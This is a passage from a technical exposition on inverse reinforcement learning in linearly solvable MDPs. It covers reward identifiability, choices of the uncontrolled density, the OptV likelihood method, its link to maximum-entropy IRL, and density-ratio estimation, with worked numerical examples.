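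Another remedy is to watch the same agent in a second environment. Suppose it moves to a two-state world that has the same rewards, but where it stays in its current state with probability 0.8 without control. Solving the Bellman equation gives a value difference of about 1.88. The part of the log ratio that depends on the end state differs between A and B by 0.9 × 1.88 = 1.69, and the part that depends on the start state, r(x) − V(x), differs by 1 − 1.88 = −0.88. An observer who assumes a discount factor of γ′ infers a reward difference of 1.69/γ′ − 0.88 in the second world, compared with 0.9/γ′ in the original.

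| Assumed discount factor | Reward difference inferred in the original world | Reward difference inferred in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The two answers agree only at the true discount factor. An observer can therefore infer γ from state transitions if they know p in both worlds and the agent keeps the same reward and γ.

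### Reward and the price of control

Subtracting one unit of reward for each unit of KL divergence is a convention. If the KL penalty has weight 1/β, the observer can recover only the product βr. For example, a reward difference of 1 with β = 1 produces the same transitions as a difference of 10 with β = 0.1.

An independent measurement of the control cost would help here, but a second environment would not, because β multiplies the reward in every environment. Without that measurement, the observer can still compare reward differences within one agent, such as whether raising the pole from hanging to horizontal increases the reward as much as raising it from horizontal to upright. Comparisons between people are less reliable, because if one person's inferred reward rises twice as steeply towards upright as another's, the first person may care twice as much about balancing the pole or may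 have half the control cost.

### The uncontrolled density as a premise

A ball on a slope has no goals, but it might move to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, wherever it starts. An observer who assumes a uniform p, with probability 1/2 for each state, calculates log ratios of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for A and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for B. Their difference is 1.386, and dividing by γ = 0.9 gives V(A) − V(B) = 1.54. The log ratios are the same from both starting states, so the rewards also differ by 1.54. The observer would wrongly infer that the ball prefers A.

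The observer with the uniform p can also make the opposite mistake. If an agent on the same slope prefers B by 1.54, its best policy is to move to each state with probability 1/2, at a control cost of 0.22 per step. The agent is constantly working against the slope, but the observer infers that it is indifferent.

Write q for the density that the observer assumes and p for the true one. Then

ln[π(y|x)/q(y|x)] = ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] + ln[p(y|x)/q(y|x)].

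The last term is the log ratio that the observer would calculate if the system had no agent. If this term is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, as it is for the ball, the observer adds the passive system's apparent reward to the agent's real reward and cannot detect the error. Otherwise, the observer can detect an error with the additivity test, but cannot tell whether it comes from p or from the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

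The agent's behaviour alone cannot determine p, because setting p equal to the observed π and the reward to zero everywhere fits any data perfectly. *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP* (Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada, 2017) finds that the LMDP solution is no longer unique when both the reward and p must be estimated from optimal behaviour. The paper therefore uses a Bayesian method, which adds prior assumptions about both unknowns, and applies it to synthetic data and records of car journeys. In its model, many drivers share one p, but each has their own reward.

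Sharing p makes part of the problem solvable, because p cancels from the difference between two drivers' log ratios, leaving ln[π₁(y|x)/π₂(y|x)]. If the drivers have the same γ, this difference obeys the ratio identity with the reward r₁ − r₂ and the value V₁ − V₂. The observer can therefore learn how the drivers' tastes differ without knowing p. The observer still can't learn what tastes they have in common, because a p that already leans towards popular places explains their journeys as well as a shared liking for those places does. Only the prior can distinguish these explanations. The same cancellation protects Uchibe and Doya's comparisons between people, since they used one set of uncontrolled transitions for everyone.

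The inferred reward has a different meaning under each of the usual choices of p.

*Physics without control.* Dvijotham and Todorov define p as the behaviour of the system in the absence of control. This is a natural choice for a pole or a robot, and the reward must then account for everything the motors or muscles do. Even standing still is evidence of a preference, because a body with slack muscles would fall. The physics must include some randomness, because a pendulum with no noise has only one possible next state and any push would give an infinite KL divergence. If an observer adds noise to avoid this, the amount added also determines how heavily the model penalizes force.

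Uchibe and Doya average the effects of random actions, p(y|x) = ∫P(y|x,u)b(u|x)du, where b(u|x) is the random policy's density for action u in state x. An experimenter can produce such data by sending random commands to the system, but has to decide how strong to make them. Suppose an object's next position is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever its current position, while the random policy gives the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. The log ratio is then a constant minus 0.375y². The observer infers that the object is drawn to the centre, when its position only varies less than it would under the random policy.

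*A uniform density.* Uchibe and Doya suggest setting p(y|x) to 1 if the observer has neither a model nor data for the uncontrolled system. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a likelihood method, in effect makes the same choice. Uchibe and Doya point out that shifting the reward and value by constants compensates for the choice of 1. These shifts correct for the density's height but not its flatness, so the effects of gravity and inertia end up in the reward. Dvijotham and Todorov regard a uniform p as particularly problematic for physical systems, because an agent can often exploit their passive motion. Whether a density is uniform also depends on the coordinates. A density that is uniform over the height of the pole's tip is proportional to |sin θ| over the angle, so it is very low near upright. An observer who used it would infer a stronger preference for upright than one who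 treated all angles as equally likely.

Uchibe used the rat's untrained behaviour as p. If that behaviour was optimal for some earlier reward, with the same γ and the same underlying p, the same cancellation occurs as with the two drivers, and the observer recovers the new reward minus the old one. Preferences that training didn't change drop out, so the result is useful for studying the effect of training but doesn't give a full account of what the rat likes.

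In the LMDP, the correct p is the transition distribution that has zero control cost for the agent. For a motor that uses energy whenever it applies torque, this is close to the physics without control. For a person who finds a familiar route effortless and a detour tiring, it may be closer to the person's habits. Evidence for the choice of p has to come from outside the controlled transitions, such as from a recording of the system with the motor switched off.

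### Theorems for agents whose actions are visible

Most general results about identifiability assume that the observer sees the agent's actions and knows where they lead. Cao and colleagues study an agent that receives a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its policy. Apart from a constant, this bonus equals a KL penalty for departing from a policy that picks all actions equally often. The log policy ratio identity for agents penalized for departing from a baseline policy therefore applies to this agent too.

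Their first theorem concerns rewards that depend on both state and action. It shows that for any function of the state chosen as the value function, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal with those values. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free.

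The theorem carries over to state transitions if the reward may depend on the whole transition. For any V, the reward r(x, y) = L(x, y) + V(x) − γV(y) fits the log ratio exactly. Setting V = 0 models the agent in the two-state world as considering only the next step, with a reward of 0.352 for each move to A and −0.548 for each move to B. Dvijotham and Todorov's uniqueness result therefore depends on the assumption that the reward is a function of the state alone.

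Cao and colleagues then show that two environments can resolve the ambiguity. An observer who sees optimal policies for the same reward under different discount factors or different transition probabilities can recover the reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when they do not differ enough. A *shaping potential* is a function of the state. Adding its discounted change along each transition to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same new function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers three environments, and two experts who differ only in their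 discount factors.

This remedy works only in some cases for an LMDP agent. If the reward depends on the whole transition, observing the agent under a different, known γ helps, but changing p while keeping the same γ does not, because the term V(x) − γV(y) cancels under every p. If the reward depends only on the state and all the states are linked, one environment is enough when the observer knows γ and p, and the observer can use a second to find γ.

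A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed number of steps, a reward that does not change over time and a final reward that the observer knows. As the deadline approaches, future rewards count for less, and the observer can use the resulting changes in the policy to separate them from immediate rewards. The states must satisfy some conditions, and a world that cycles through groups of states in a fixed order, like the watchman's two floors, does not meet them. The idea also works for state transitions, because the immediate reward cancels in the change in the log ratio from one time step to the next, leaving only values.

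Identifying the reward amounts to solving a system of linear equations. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the observer's model of the agent is wrong. They analyse three standard models, in which the agent always takes an optimal action, takes better actions more often but sometimes errs, or maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, like the agent of Cao and colleagues. They find that the ambiguity of the reward does no harm in the environment where the observer learned it, but may lead to wrong predictions in a new one. They also find that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities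 can produce a very large error in the reward.

Skalse and Abate do not cover LMDPs, so their theorems do not apply directly to state-only data, but the algebra of the ratio identity leads to similar conclusions. The observer who assumed γ′ = 0.5 in the original two-state world inferred a reward difference of 1.8 and predicts the agent's behaviour there perfectly. In the second world, where the agent tends to stay put, the same observer predicts a 0.46 probability of moving from B to A, while the true probability is 0.58.

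People may not have a single γ. Most methods assume that the weight of future rewards falls by the same factor at each step, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research in which *hyperbolic* discounting, where the weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later, describes people better. If people discount this way, no choice of γ would make the ratio identity exact.

One response is to learn the model of the agent from data as well. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical result that degenerate solutions always exist when an algorithm learns the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data and prefers the simplest combination. The LMDP with p = π and zero reward is closely related. Skalse and Abate also cite more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the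 errors shrank as the models improved.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. Their method suits settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, such as a robotics laboratory that can vary the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every trial. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a reliable estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that would add the most information about the reward. It measures this information by how sensitive the optimal policy is to each possible change in the reward. Changes that amount to a shaping potential, or that affect only unreachable states, have no effect on the policy, so no number of demonstrations in that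 environment can reveal them.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the agent's loss from following the learned reward is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, in any of the available environments. They also prove that this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They assume that the observer sees the actions, knows the strength of the entropy bonus and can write the reward as a weighted sum of known features. If the assumed strength is wrong, their guarantees hold with an additional error.

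An observer of state transitions who could alter p would face a similar choice. In the two-state example, a second world where the uncontrolled probability of moving to A is 0.8 from both states would not help the observer find γ. The values of A and B would again differ by 1, and for any γ′ the observer would infer a reward difference of 0.9/γ′ in both worlds. The world where the agent tends to stay put is informative because the agent's current state affects where it can easily go next.

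## The likelihood route

OptV, the algorithm that Dvijotham and Todorov published in 2010, takes as input a list of observed transitions and the uncontrolled density p. The transitions need not form a continuous recording, because the algorithm uses only pairs of successive states. It searches for the value function V that makes those pairs most probable and then calculates the reward from V.

### Scoring a value function

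Suppose there are finitely many states, so that the normalising integral N(x) is a sum over the possible next states. An optimal agent in an LMDP moves from x to y with probability p(y|x)exp(γV(y))/N(x). The log-likelihood of the observed transitions (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on is therefore

Σᵢ [ln p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + γV(yᵢ) − ln N(xᵢ)].

The first term does not depend on V, so OptV drops it. Reversing the sign of the rest gives the quantity that OptV minimises:

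J(V) = Σᵢ [ln N(xᵢ) − γV(yᵢ)].

Raising V at a state the agent often enters lowers J through the second term. It also raises N at every state from which the agent could have moved there, which penalises the candidate for each time the agent went elsewhere.

Transitions with the same start state share the same N, so one can group them. Let b(x) be the number of transitions that start in x and a(y) the number that end in y. Then

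J(V) = Σₓ b(x) ln N(x) − γ Σ_y a(y)V(y).

With a million transitions among a hundred states, evaluating J requires only a hundred values of N. Setting the derivative with respect to V(y) to zero gives a(y) = Σₓ b(x)π(y|x), so the fitted agent must enter each state as often as the real one did.

J depends only on these counts, not on which start state went with which end state. For example, an observer might record 500 transitions from A and 500 from B for the agent that stays in its current state with probability 0.8, in a world where p is 1/2. The agent enters each state 500 times, so OptV returns equal values for A and B and predicts that the agent moves at random, as it would for an agent that does move at random. This agent fails the additivity test, but J can't be used to detect this, so the observer has to compare the predicted pairs with the observed ones separately.

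### Why OptV searches over V

A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global one, so a search that only goes downhill cannot get stuck at a higher local minimum.

J is convex in V. The term with the counts a(y) is linear in V, so J is convex if ln N(x) is convex for every x. If one adds t × d(y) to V(y), where d is any function of the state, the second derivative of ln N(x) with respect to t is γ² times the variance of d(y) under the fitted π(y|x). A variance is never negative, so ln N(x) is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The variance is zero if d has the same value at all the next states, and J is then flat in that direction. This flat direction corresponds to the undetermined constant in V, which the analyst can remove by fixing the value of one state.

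The same problem can be written in terms of z(y) = exp(γV(y)). J then contains −a(y) ln z(y), which is convex, and the logarithm of a weighted sum of the z(y), which is concave, so J need not be convex in z. Dvijotham and Todorov tried minimising over z and found it slower and prone to local minima.

The difference shows up in *Newton's method*, which approximates a function near the current guess by a parabola and jumps to the parabola's turning point. Suppose an observer of the two-state world with γ = 0.9 records 1,000 transitions, of which 711 end in A and 289 in B. Write u for γ[V(A) − V(B)]. Apart from a constant, J is 1,000 ln(1 + eᵘ) − 711u. From u = 0, Newton's method jumps to 0.844 and then settles at 0.900. Dividing by γ gives the true value difference of 1. If the observer instead fixes z(B) at 1 and searches over z(A), the minimum is at 2.46. But at z(A) = 6 the function curves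 downwards, so Newton's method jumps to the parabola's highest point, at about 43. OptV searches over V and also shortens any jump that doesn't reduce J by enough.

The last step is to compute the reward, r(x) = V(x) − ln N(x). In the two-state world, N is the same for both states, so the rewards also differ by 1. The search finds only the product γV, so the observer does not need γ until they separate V from this product. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore use the same minimisation for agents that discount, agents that stop at a terminal state and agents that maximise their average reward, and change only the formula for the reward.

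Estimating a separate value for each state works poorly with few data. If the agent could have entered a state but never did, J keeps falling as the value of that state goes to minus infinity. One remedy is to write V as a weighted sum of a few chosen functions, called features, so that data about one state also help estimate the values of others. J remains convex in the weights. The smoothness constraint that Yamaguchi and colleagues added in their worm study serves the same purpose.

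### Fitting the reward directly

Dvijotham and Todorov also tried searching over rewards, with an algorithm they call OptQ. Scoring a candidate reward requires computing how an agent with that reward would behave, which means solving the agent's control problem. For an agent that sums undiscounted rewards until it reaches a terminal state, the Bellman equation is linear in z, with one equation for each non-terminal state. On a 70-by-70 grid, OptQ must solve close to 4,900 equations again for every candidate. OptV doesn't need to solve them because it starts from the values and computes the reward from them.

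The negative log-likelihood is also convex in the rewards. Solving the equations amounts to adding up, over all paths from x to a terminal state, the uncontrolled probability of the path times the exponential of its total reward. The logarithm of this sum is convex in the rewards for the same reason that ln N(x) is convex in V. OptQ calculates the slope of J from an explicit formula, but the second derivatives that Newton's method needs are too cumbersome, so it approximates them from successive slopes.

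If both algorithms use a table with one entry per state, they give the same answer. With features, their answers generally differ because a weighted sum of features for V does not correspond to a weighted sum for r. Analysts often find it easier to think of features for a reward, such as distance from a target, than for a value function. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that other inverse methods also need features for values or policies when the control problem is too large to solve exactly. They recommend fitting V first, then approximating the resulting reward by regression.

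Their concern about repeated control problems came partly from a project on aerobatic helicopters. They recount that Abbeel and colleagues first tried their own inverse method on the helicopter, then gave up and recorded reference trajectories flown by human pilots instead.

### The link to maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. The method starts with the average values of certain features of the demonstrated trajectories, such as how often they visit each state. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce these averages, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) explain in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding this distribution is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations within a family of distributions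 of exponential form. In the simplest case, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

Dvijotham and Todorov showed which control problem this method inverts. Take an agent in an LMDP that sums undiscounted rewards until it reaches a terminal state, and add the ratio identity over all the steps of one trajectory. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the values at the two ends remain. The value of the terminal state is its reward, which leaves

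ln[π(trajectory)/p(trajectory)] = total reward − V(start).

The controlled probability of a trajectory is therefore its uncontrolled probability times the exponential of its total reward, divided by exp(V(start)). If p is uniform, this has the maximum-entropy form, and exp(V(start)) corresponds to the *partition function*, the constant that makes the trajectory probabilities add up to 1. Maximum-entropy IRL is therefore a special case of OptQ, and it is just as slow because calculating the partition function is equivalent to solving the control problem.

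If a state has k possible successors, a uniform p gives each of them probability 1/k, and the trajectory's probability includes that factor. The reward in the maximum-entropy formula is therefore lower than the LMDP reward by ln k. The difference is 2.08 in an open grid cell with eight neighbours and 1.10 in a corner cell with three. An analyst comparing rewards from the two formulas has to allow for it.

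*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* connects a later version of the method, maximum causal entropy, to estimators that economists developed independently. The economists attribute the apparent randomness of an agent's choices to shocks that affect the agent but that the observer cannot see. The methods from both fields solve optimisation problems of a common form.

### The 2010 experiments

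In their first experiment, Dvijotham and Todorov used an ordinary Markov decision process to generate the behaviour, so that OptV's model of the agent was slightly wrong. The agent moved around a grid with obstacles. It had one action for each neighbouring cell, including diagonal ones, and each action succeeded with probability 0.9. The cost depended only on the agent's cell, and γ was 0.5. They gave every algorithm the exact frequencies with which the optimal agent visited each state, which is equivalent to unlimited data. Embedding the problem in an LMDP gave a uniform p.

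OptV was substantially faster than three earlier algorithms on every grid tested, and it inferred a value function very similar to the true one. OptQ, which is the same as maximum-entropy IRL here, gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. Ng and Russell's method selected a reward that led to quite different values. Two other algorithms, by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and colleagues, recovered the agent's policy exactly but did not recover a reward or value function. The cost of OptV's policy was 6% above optimal on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above optimal on a grid of size 40. Because the data were exact, these percentages measure the error from using the wrong model of the agent and exclude error from limited observation.

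The second experiment used a pendulum that had to reach a small region around upright at low speed. The experimenters divided its angles and speeds into a 70-by-70 grid and gave the algorithms the optimal transition probabilities. OptV recovered the optimal policy with a relative error below one in a billion. Its policy had an average cost of 13.06, compared with 57.21 for Syed and colleagues' algorithm and 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's. The comparison favours OptV because the pendulum was an LMDP of the kind OptV assumes. To reduce running time, the experimenters also limited the other two algorithms to a set of torques, 70 for Syed and colleagues' and 10 for Abbeel and Ng's.

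Only the third experiment tested OptV with limited data. A pendulum acted as a metronome, with the highest reward for moving at a constant speed in either direction, and the algorithms were given 12,000 transitions. OptV did poorly when it used a table of separate values. On a 70-by-70 grid, 12,000 transitions would average fewer than three per cell.

A variant called OptVA did much better. It represents V as a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped functions and adjusts their positions and widths as well as their weights. J is convex in the weights but not in the positions and widths, so a bad starting point could lead to a bad answer. OptVA starts by placing the functions where the data are dense, assuming that a good controller spends most of its time in good states. It then alternates between finding the best weights for the current functions and adjusting the functions to reduce J further.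 The values inferred with the initial functions only vaguely resembled the true ones, but after adjustment they were quite accurate.

### The normalising integral in continuous spaces

When the state is continuous, N(x) is an integral, and for most value functions it has no formula. Suppose V is a weighted sum of features ψ(y). The gradient of the log-likelihood is then γ times the sum, over the observed transitions, of

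ψ(yᵢ) − ∫π(y|xᵢ)ψ(y)dy.

This is the feature vector of the state the agent reached, minus the average feature vector of the states the fitted agent would reach from the same start. The average depends on the weights through π, so with 300 transitions and 100 weight updates, the algorithm must compute 30,000 integrals.

OptVA replaces each integral with a sum over a grid of points around the average next state. The grid can be small because, over a short step, p is close to zero almost everywhere else. It also only has to cover the directions in which noise moves the state. In the simulated pole, noise acts only on the angular speed, so each integral has one dimension although the state has two. But for a body with six independently disturbed joints, a grid with 20 points per direction again has 64 million points for each start state.

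For such cases Dvijotham and Todorov suggest *cubature*, which evaluates the integrand at a few well-chosen points and takes a weighted average. For a normal density in six dimensions, a common rule uses only 12 points. In one dimension it uses two, one standard deviation on either side of the mean. If γV rises linearly by 0.5 per standard deviation, the exact integral is 1.133 times the value of exp(γV) at the mean, and the rule gives 1.128 times that value. If γV rises by 2 per standard deviation, the exact factor is 7.39 and the rule gives 3.76. The inferred reward at that state would then be too high by about 0.68, the logarithm of the ratio between the two factors. Cubature suits short steps and value functions that change gradually, and it requires p to be normal or close to normal.

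Uchibe and Doya allow for other shapes of p in *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*. To compare OptV with their own method, they estimate the gradient with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from π without computing N. Starting from a next state y, the algorithm draws a candidate y′ from p(y|x) and moves to it with probability exp(γV(y′) − γV(y)), or with certainty if that number exceeds 1. N appears in both π(y′|x) and π(y|x), so it cancels from their ratio. In the two-state world, the algorithm always moves from B to a candidate A, and moves from A to a candidate B with probability e^−0.9, or 0.407. In the long run it spends 71.1% of its time at A, which is the correct controlled probability.

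The samples are random and successive samples are correlated, so an accurate average requires many of them, again for each start state and each update. The final step also requires ln N(x), which these samples do not directly provide. One can estimate N(x) by drawing next states from p and averaging exp(γV(y)), but if the agent's preferred states are rare under p, a few draws dominate the average.

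The patent claims that OptV "cannot solve continuous problems in practice". The metronome experiment contradicts this for a two-dimensional state. The objection is much stronger for high-dimensional systems. Dvijotham and Todorov themselves write that a grid is not feasible for such systems.

### Sampling whole trajectories

Another way to avoid the integrals over next states is to work with entire trajectories. Boularias and colleagues start from a baseline policy and the distribution Q that it produces over trajectories of a fixed length. They look for the distribution P with the smallest KL divergence from Q whose average features match the demonstrations within a tolerance. The solution is

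P(τ) = Q(τ)exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ),

where τ is a trajectory, f(τ) lists its total features, θ contains the reward weights and Z(θ) is the partition function. It has the same form as the trajectory probabilities in an LMDP. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the maximum-entropy method from the KL divergence too, and so treats the two methods together.

To fit θ, the analyst needs the average features under P, which Boularias and colleagues estimate by *importance sampling*. The analyst runs any convenient policy, records the trajectories and weights each one to correct for how it was produced. Each trajectory's weight is the probability of its actions under the baseline, divided by their probability under the policy that generated the trajectory, times exp(θ·f(τ)). The state-transition probabilities cancel, so the analyst does not need to know how the system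 responds to actions. However, the method requires the actions, complete trajectories and a set of recordings besides the demonstrations.

Boularias and colleagues tested the relative-entropy method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and on a 50-by-50 grid, with ten demonstrations in each case. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL using a transition model learned from the same extra samples. On the racetrack, where cars always started from the same line, both methods learned rewards that led to nearly optimal driving. On the grid, where the agent could start anywhere, the learned model was inaccurate, and maximum-entropy IRL missed the high reward at the goal. The relative-entropy method recovered a reward similar to the true one with only ten additional trajectories.

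Long trajectories make importance sampling harder. If the analyst samples from the baseline and two trajectories differ in total reward by 10, the better one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. A thousand samples may then carry little more information than one. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) addresses this by updating the sampling policy as the reward estimate improves, so that it samples trajectories with high estimated reward. This reintroduces some of the agent's control problem, although the algorithm does not solve it fully before each reward update.

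Path-integral methods by Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) and by Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) also maximise the likelihood of whole trajectories. Uchibe and Doya note that these methods need no model of the system but, unlike OptV, cannot use isolated transitions.

### Learning the dynamics too

OptV drops the term ln p(y|x) from the likelihood because the observer already knows p. Dvijotham and Todorov suggest that one could keep the term and estimate p along with V, under additional assumptions about p. The priors that Kohjima and colleagues use are an example of such assumptions.

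An observer who sees the agent's actions can learn more about the dynamics from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) maximises one likelihood over three unknowns: the reward, the true transition probabilities and the transition probabilities that the agent believes in. The observed outcomes are evidence of the true probabilities, while the agent's choices are evidence of its reward and beliefs, including its beliefs about actions it never takes. For example, a driver who wants to get home but always avoids one road may expect the road to be slow, or may just dislike it. How well the observer can distinguish these explanations depends on how much the model restricts the reward. The algorithm solves the agent's control problem at every update, which OptV was designed to avoid.

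Jain, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, need neither a transition model nor a second set of recordings. They estimate how good each action is with Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that updates its estimates from individual transitions. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent takes the best action at the next step, and taking this maximum makes the likelihood impossible to differentiate at some points. Jain and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with either a plain average over actions or an average that gives better actions more weight. They report that the plain average worked significantly better on a small grid and on recordings of cars merging onto a congested freeway. The plain average is an odd model of a skilled agent, because it evaluates each action as if the agent would choose at random afterwards. Their main measure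 was the likelihood of the demonstrations, but a reward can predict behaviour well without being the agent's own.

### A convex problem without an integral over V

An LMDP agent chooses the distribution of its next state, which a real machine often cannot do. Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, instead model an agent that chooses actions at random and pays a KL penalty for departing from a reference behaviour. Its probability of taking action u in state x is proportional to

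w(x,u)exp(E[V(y)|x,u]),

where w(x,u) depends on the reference behaviour and the system's dynamics but not on V, and E[V(y)|x,u] is the average value of the next state.

The negative log-likelihood of the actions is convex in V for the same reason as in OptV, but it is easier to compute because the average over next states is inside the exponential. If V is a weighted sum of features, the observer can compute each feature's average in advance for every observed state and possible action. Evaluating the likelihood at new weights then requires only a sum over actions. This precomputation isn't possible in OptV, where the exponential is inside the integral. The observer must see the actions and have a model of where they lead, though the model can come from data.

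Garrabe and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated pendulum task with about 300 observed pairs of states and actions. It recovered the cost function in 40 seconds on average. Two maximum-entropy methods took 25 and 28 minutes and were less accurate. The agent looked only one step ahead, so the algorithm could estimate the cost directly, without separating it from later costs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about performance on agents that plan further ahead. In another test, they inferred a navigation cost from four trajectories of a small wheeled robot, and a controller using that cost brought the robot to its destination from new starting positions.

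### When the actions and the agent's beliefs are hidden

People who reach for a cup do not know exactly where their hand is, and an observer sees neither their muscle commands nor their beliefs about the hand's position. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) derive an approximate likelihood for this situation using only the observed states.

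The current state is no longer enough to predict the next one, because the agent acts on hidden beliefs that depend on everything it has sensed so far. The state and belief together are enough, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the agent's current belief. At each step it predicts the next state and belief together, computes the likelihood of the observed state, and updates the distribution. These calculations have no exact solution for a nonlinear system, so the algorithm linearizes the dynamics around the observed trajectory and treats all the distributions as normal. It estimates the missing muscle commands only to decide where to linearize.

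Straub and colleagues simulated agents in four tasks, with 100 settings of the unknown parameters per task and 50 trajectories for each setting. The parameters were the penalty on control, the penalty on moving fast at the end, the noise in the agent's movements and the noise in its senses. As a baseline, they used a maximum-causal-entropy method with estimated actions and no model of the agent's senses. The table lists the median error as a fraction of the parameter's true value.

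| Task | Straub and colleagues | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigating to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The simulated agents matched the assumptions of Straub and colleagues' method, so the errors would probably be larger with real people. Still, the method estimates control cost and movement noise separately, whereas in an LMDP the noise determines the control cost.

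In another simulation, an agent that could sense its position better near a light moved first towards the light and then to its target. The method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, while the baseline inferred that the agent liked being in that part of the room. OptV could make the same mistake, because an LMDP agent always knows its state and so has no reason to gather information.

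Straub and colleagues' method needs formulas for the dynamics and the noise, with at most a few unknown parameters. They expect inaccurate results if an agent's beliefs have several peaks, for instance if it thinks it could be in either of two rooms. They also doubt that the method would work with many unknown parameters, because the search could stop at a local minimum and several combinations of parameters could fit equally well.

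## The ratio route, step by step

The ratio route starts from two samples of transitions (x, y). An observer records N_π transitions while the agent pursues its objective and N_p while nobody exerts purposeful control. Each sample can combine transitions from many separate recordings, in any order. Uchibe and Doya used 300 transitions per sample for the simulated pole, and Uchibe used 100,000 per sample for the board game Reversi.

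### Two ways to split the log ratio

If both samples contained many transitions from the same start state x, the observer could simply compare how often each next state followed. In a continuous system, a start state rarely occurs twice, so the observer has to pool information from similar states. *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* gives two ways to break the problem into parts that standard statistical methods can estimate:

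ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = ln π(y|x) − ln p(y|x)

ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = ln[π(x,y)/p(x,y)] − ln[π(x)/p(x)].

Here π(x) is the density of start states in the controlled sample, π(x,y) = π(x)π(y|x) is the density of pairs (x,y), and p(x) and p(x,y) are the corresponding densities for the uncontrolled sample. The lower formula requires only two density ratios, instead of the two conditional densities in the upper one.

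The start-state term ln[π(x)/p(x)] corrects for how the observer gathered the samples. Someone who balances a pole well keeps it near upright most of the time, so transitions that start near upright are common in the controlled sample wherever they lead. The term is zero if both samples have the same distribution of start states, which an experimenter with a simulator can arrange by drawing start states uniformly for both. For a set of Atari games, Uchibe started from every state that a human player had reached, took one random action and recorded the next state, because a player who acted at random throughout lost too early to explore the game. For Reversi, he took the controlled transitions from the winners of games between three programs and the uncontrolled ones from games between two random players, so he had to estimate the start-state term.

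If the term is not zero and the observer leaves it out, the inferred reward becomes r(x) + ln[π(x)/p(x)], because r(x) is the only part of the ratio identity that can absorb an arbitrary function of the start state. This overrates the states where the agent spends its time. In a later robot arm experiment, Uchibe and Doya found that estimating this term was vital when the learning robot and the expert started from different positions.

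### Estimating the two conditional densities

*Least-squares conditional density estimation* (LSCDE) is one method for the upper formula. Sugiyama, Takeuchi and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional Density Estimation via Least-Squares Density Ratio Estimation*, introduced it and tested it on data that included the transitions of a robot. The method models π(y|x) as a weighted sum α·φ(x,y), where φ lists a set of bell-shaped functions and α their weights. It looks for the weights that minimise

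½∫∫[α·φ(x,y) − π(y|x)]² π(x) dx dy + (λ/2)|α|².

The term with λ penalises large weights. The unknown density seems to make the integral impossible to evaluate, but expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both α and π(y|x). That term is −∫∫α·φ(x,y)π(x,y)dx dy, which the observer can estimate by averaging over the observed pairs. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

½αᵀHα − h·α + (λ/2)|α|²,

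where h is the average of φ(x,y) over the observed pairs and H is the average of ∫φ(x,y)φ(x,y)ᵀdy over the observed start states. This integral has an exact formula for bell-shaped functions. The minimum is at α = (H + λI)⁻¹h. The method then replaces negative weights with zero, since a density cannot be negative, and rescales the result at each x so that it integrates to 1. The observer repeats the procedure on the uncontrolled sample to get p(y|x) and subtracts one logarithm from the other.

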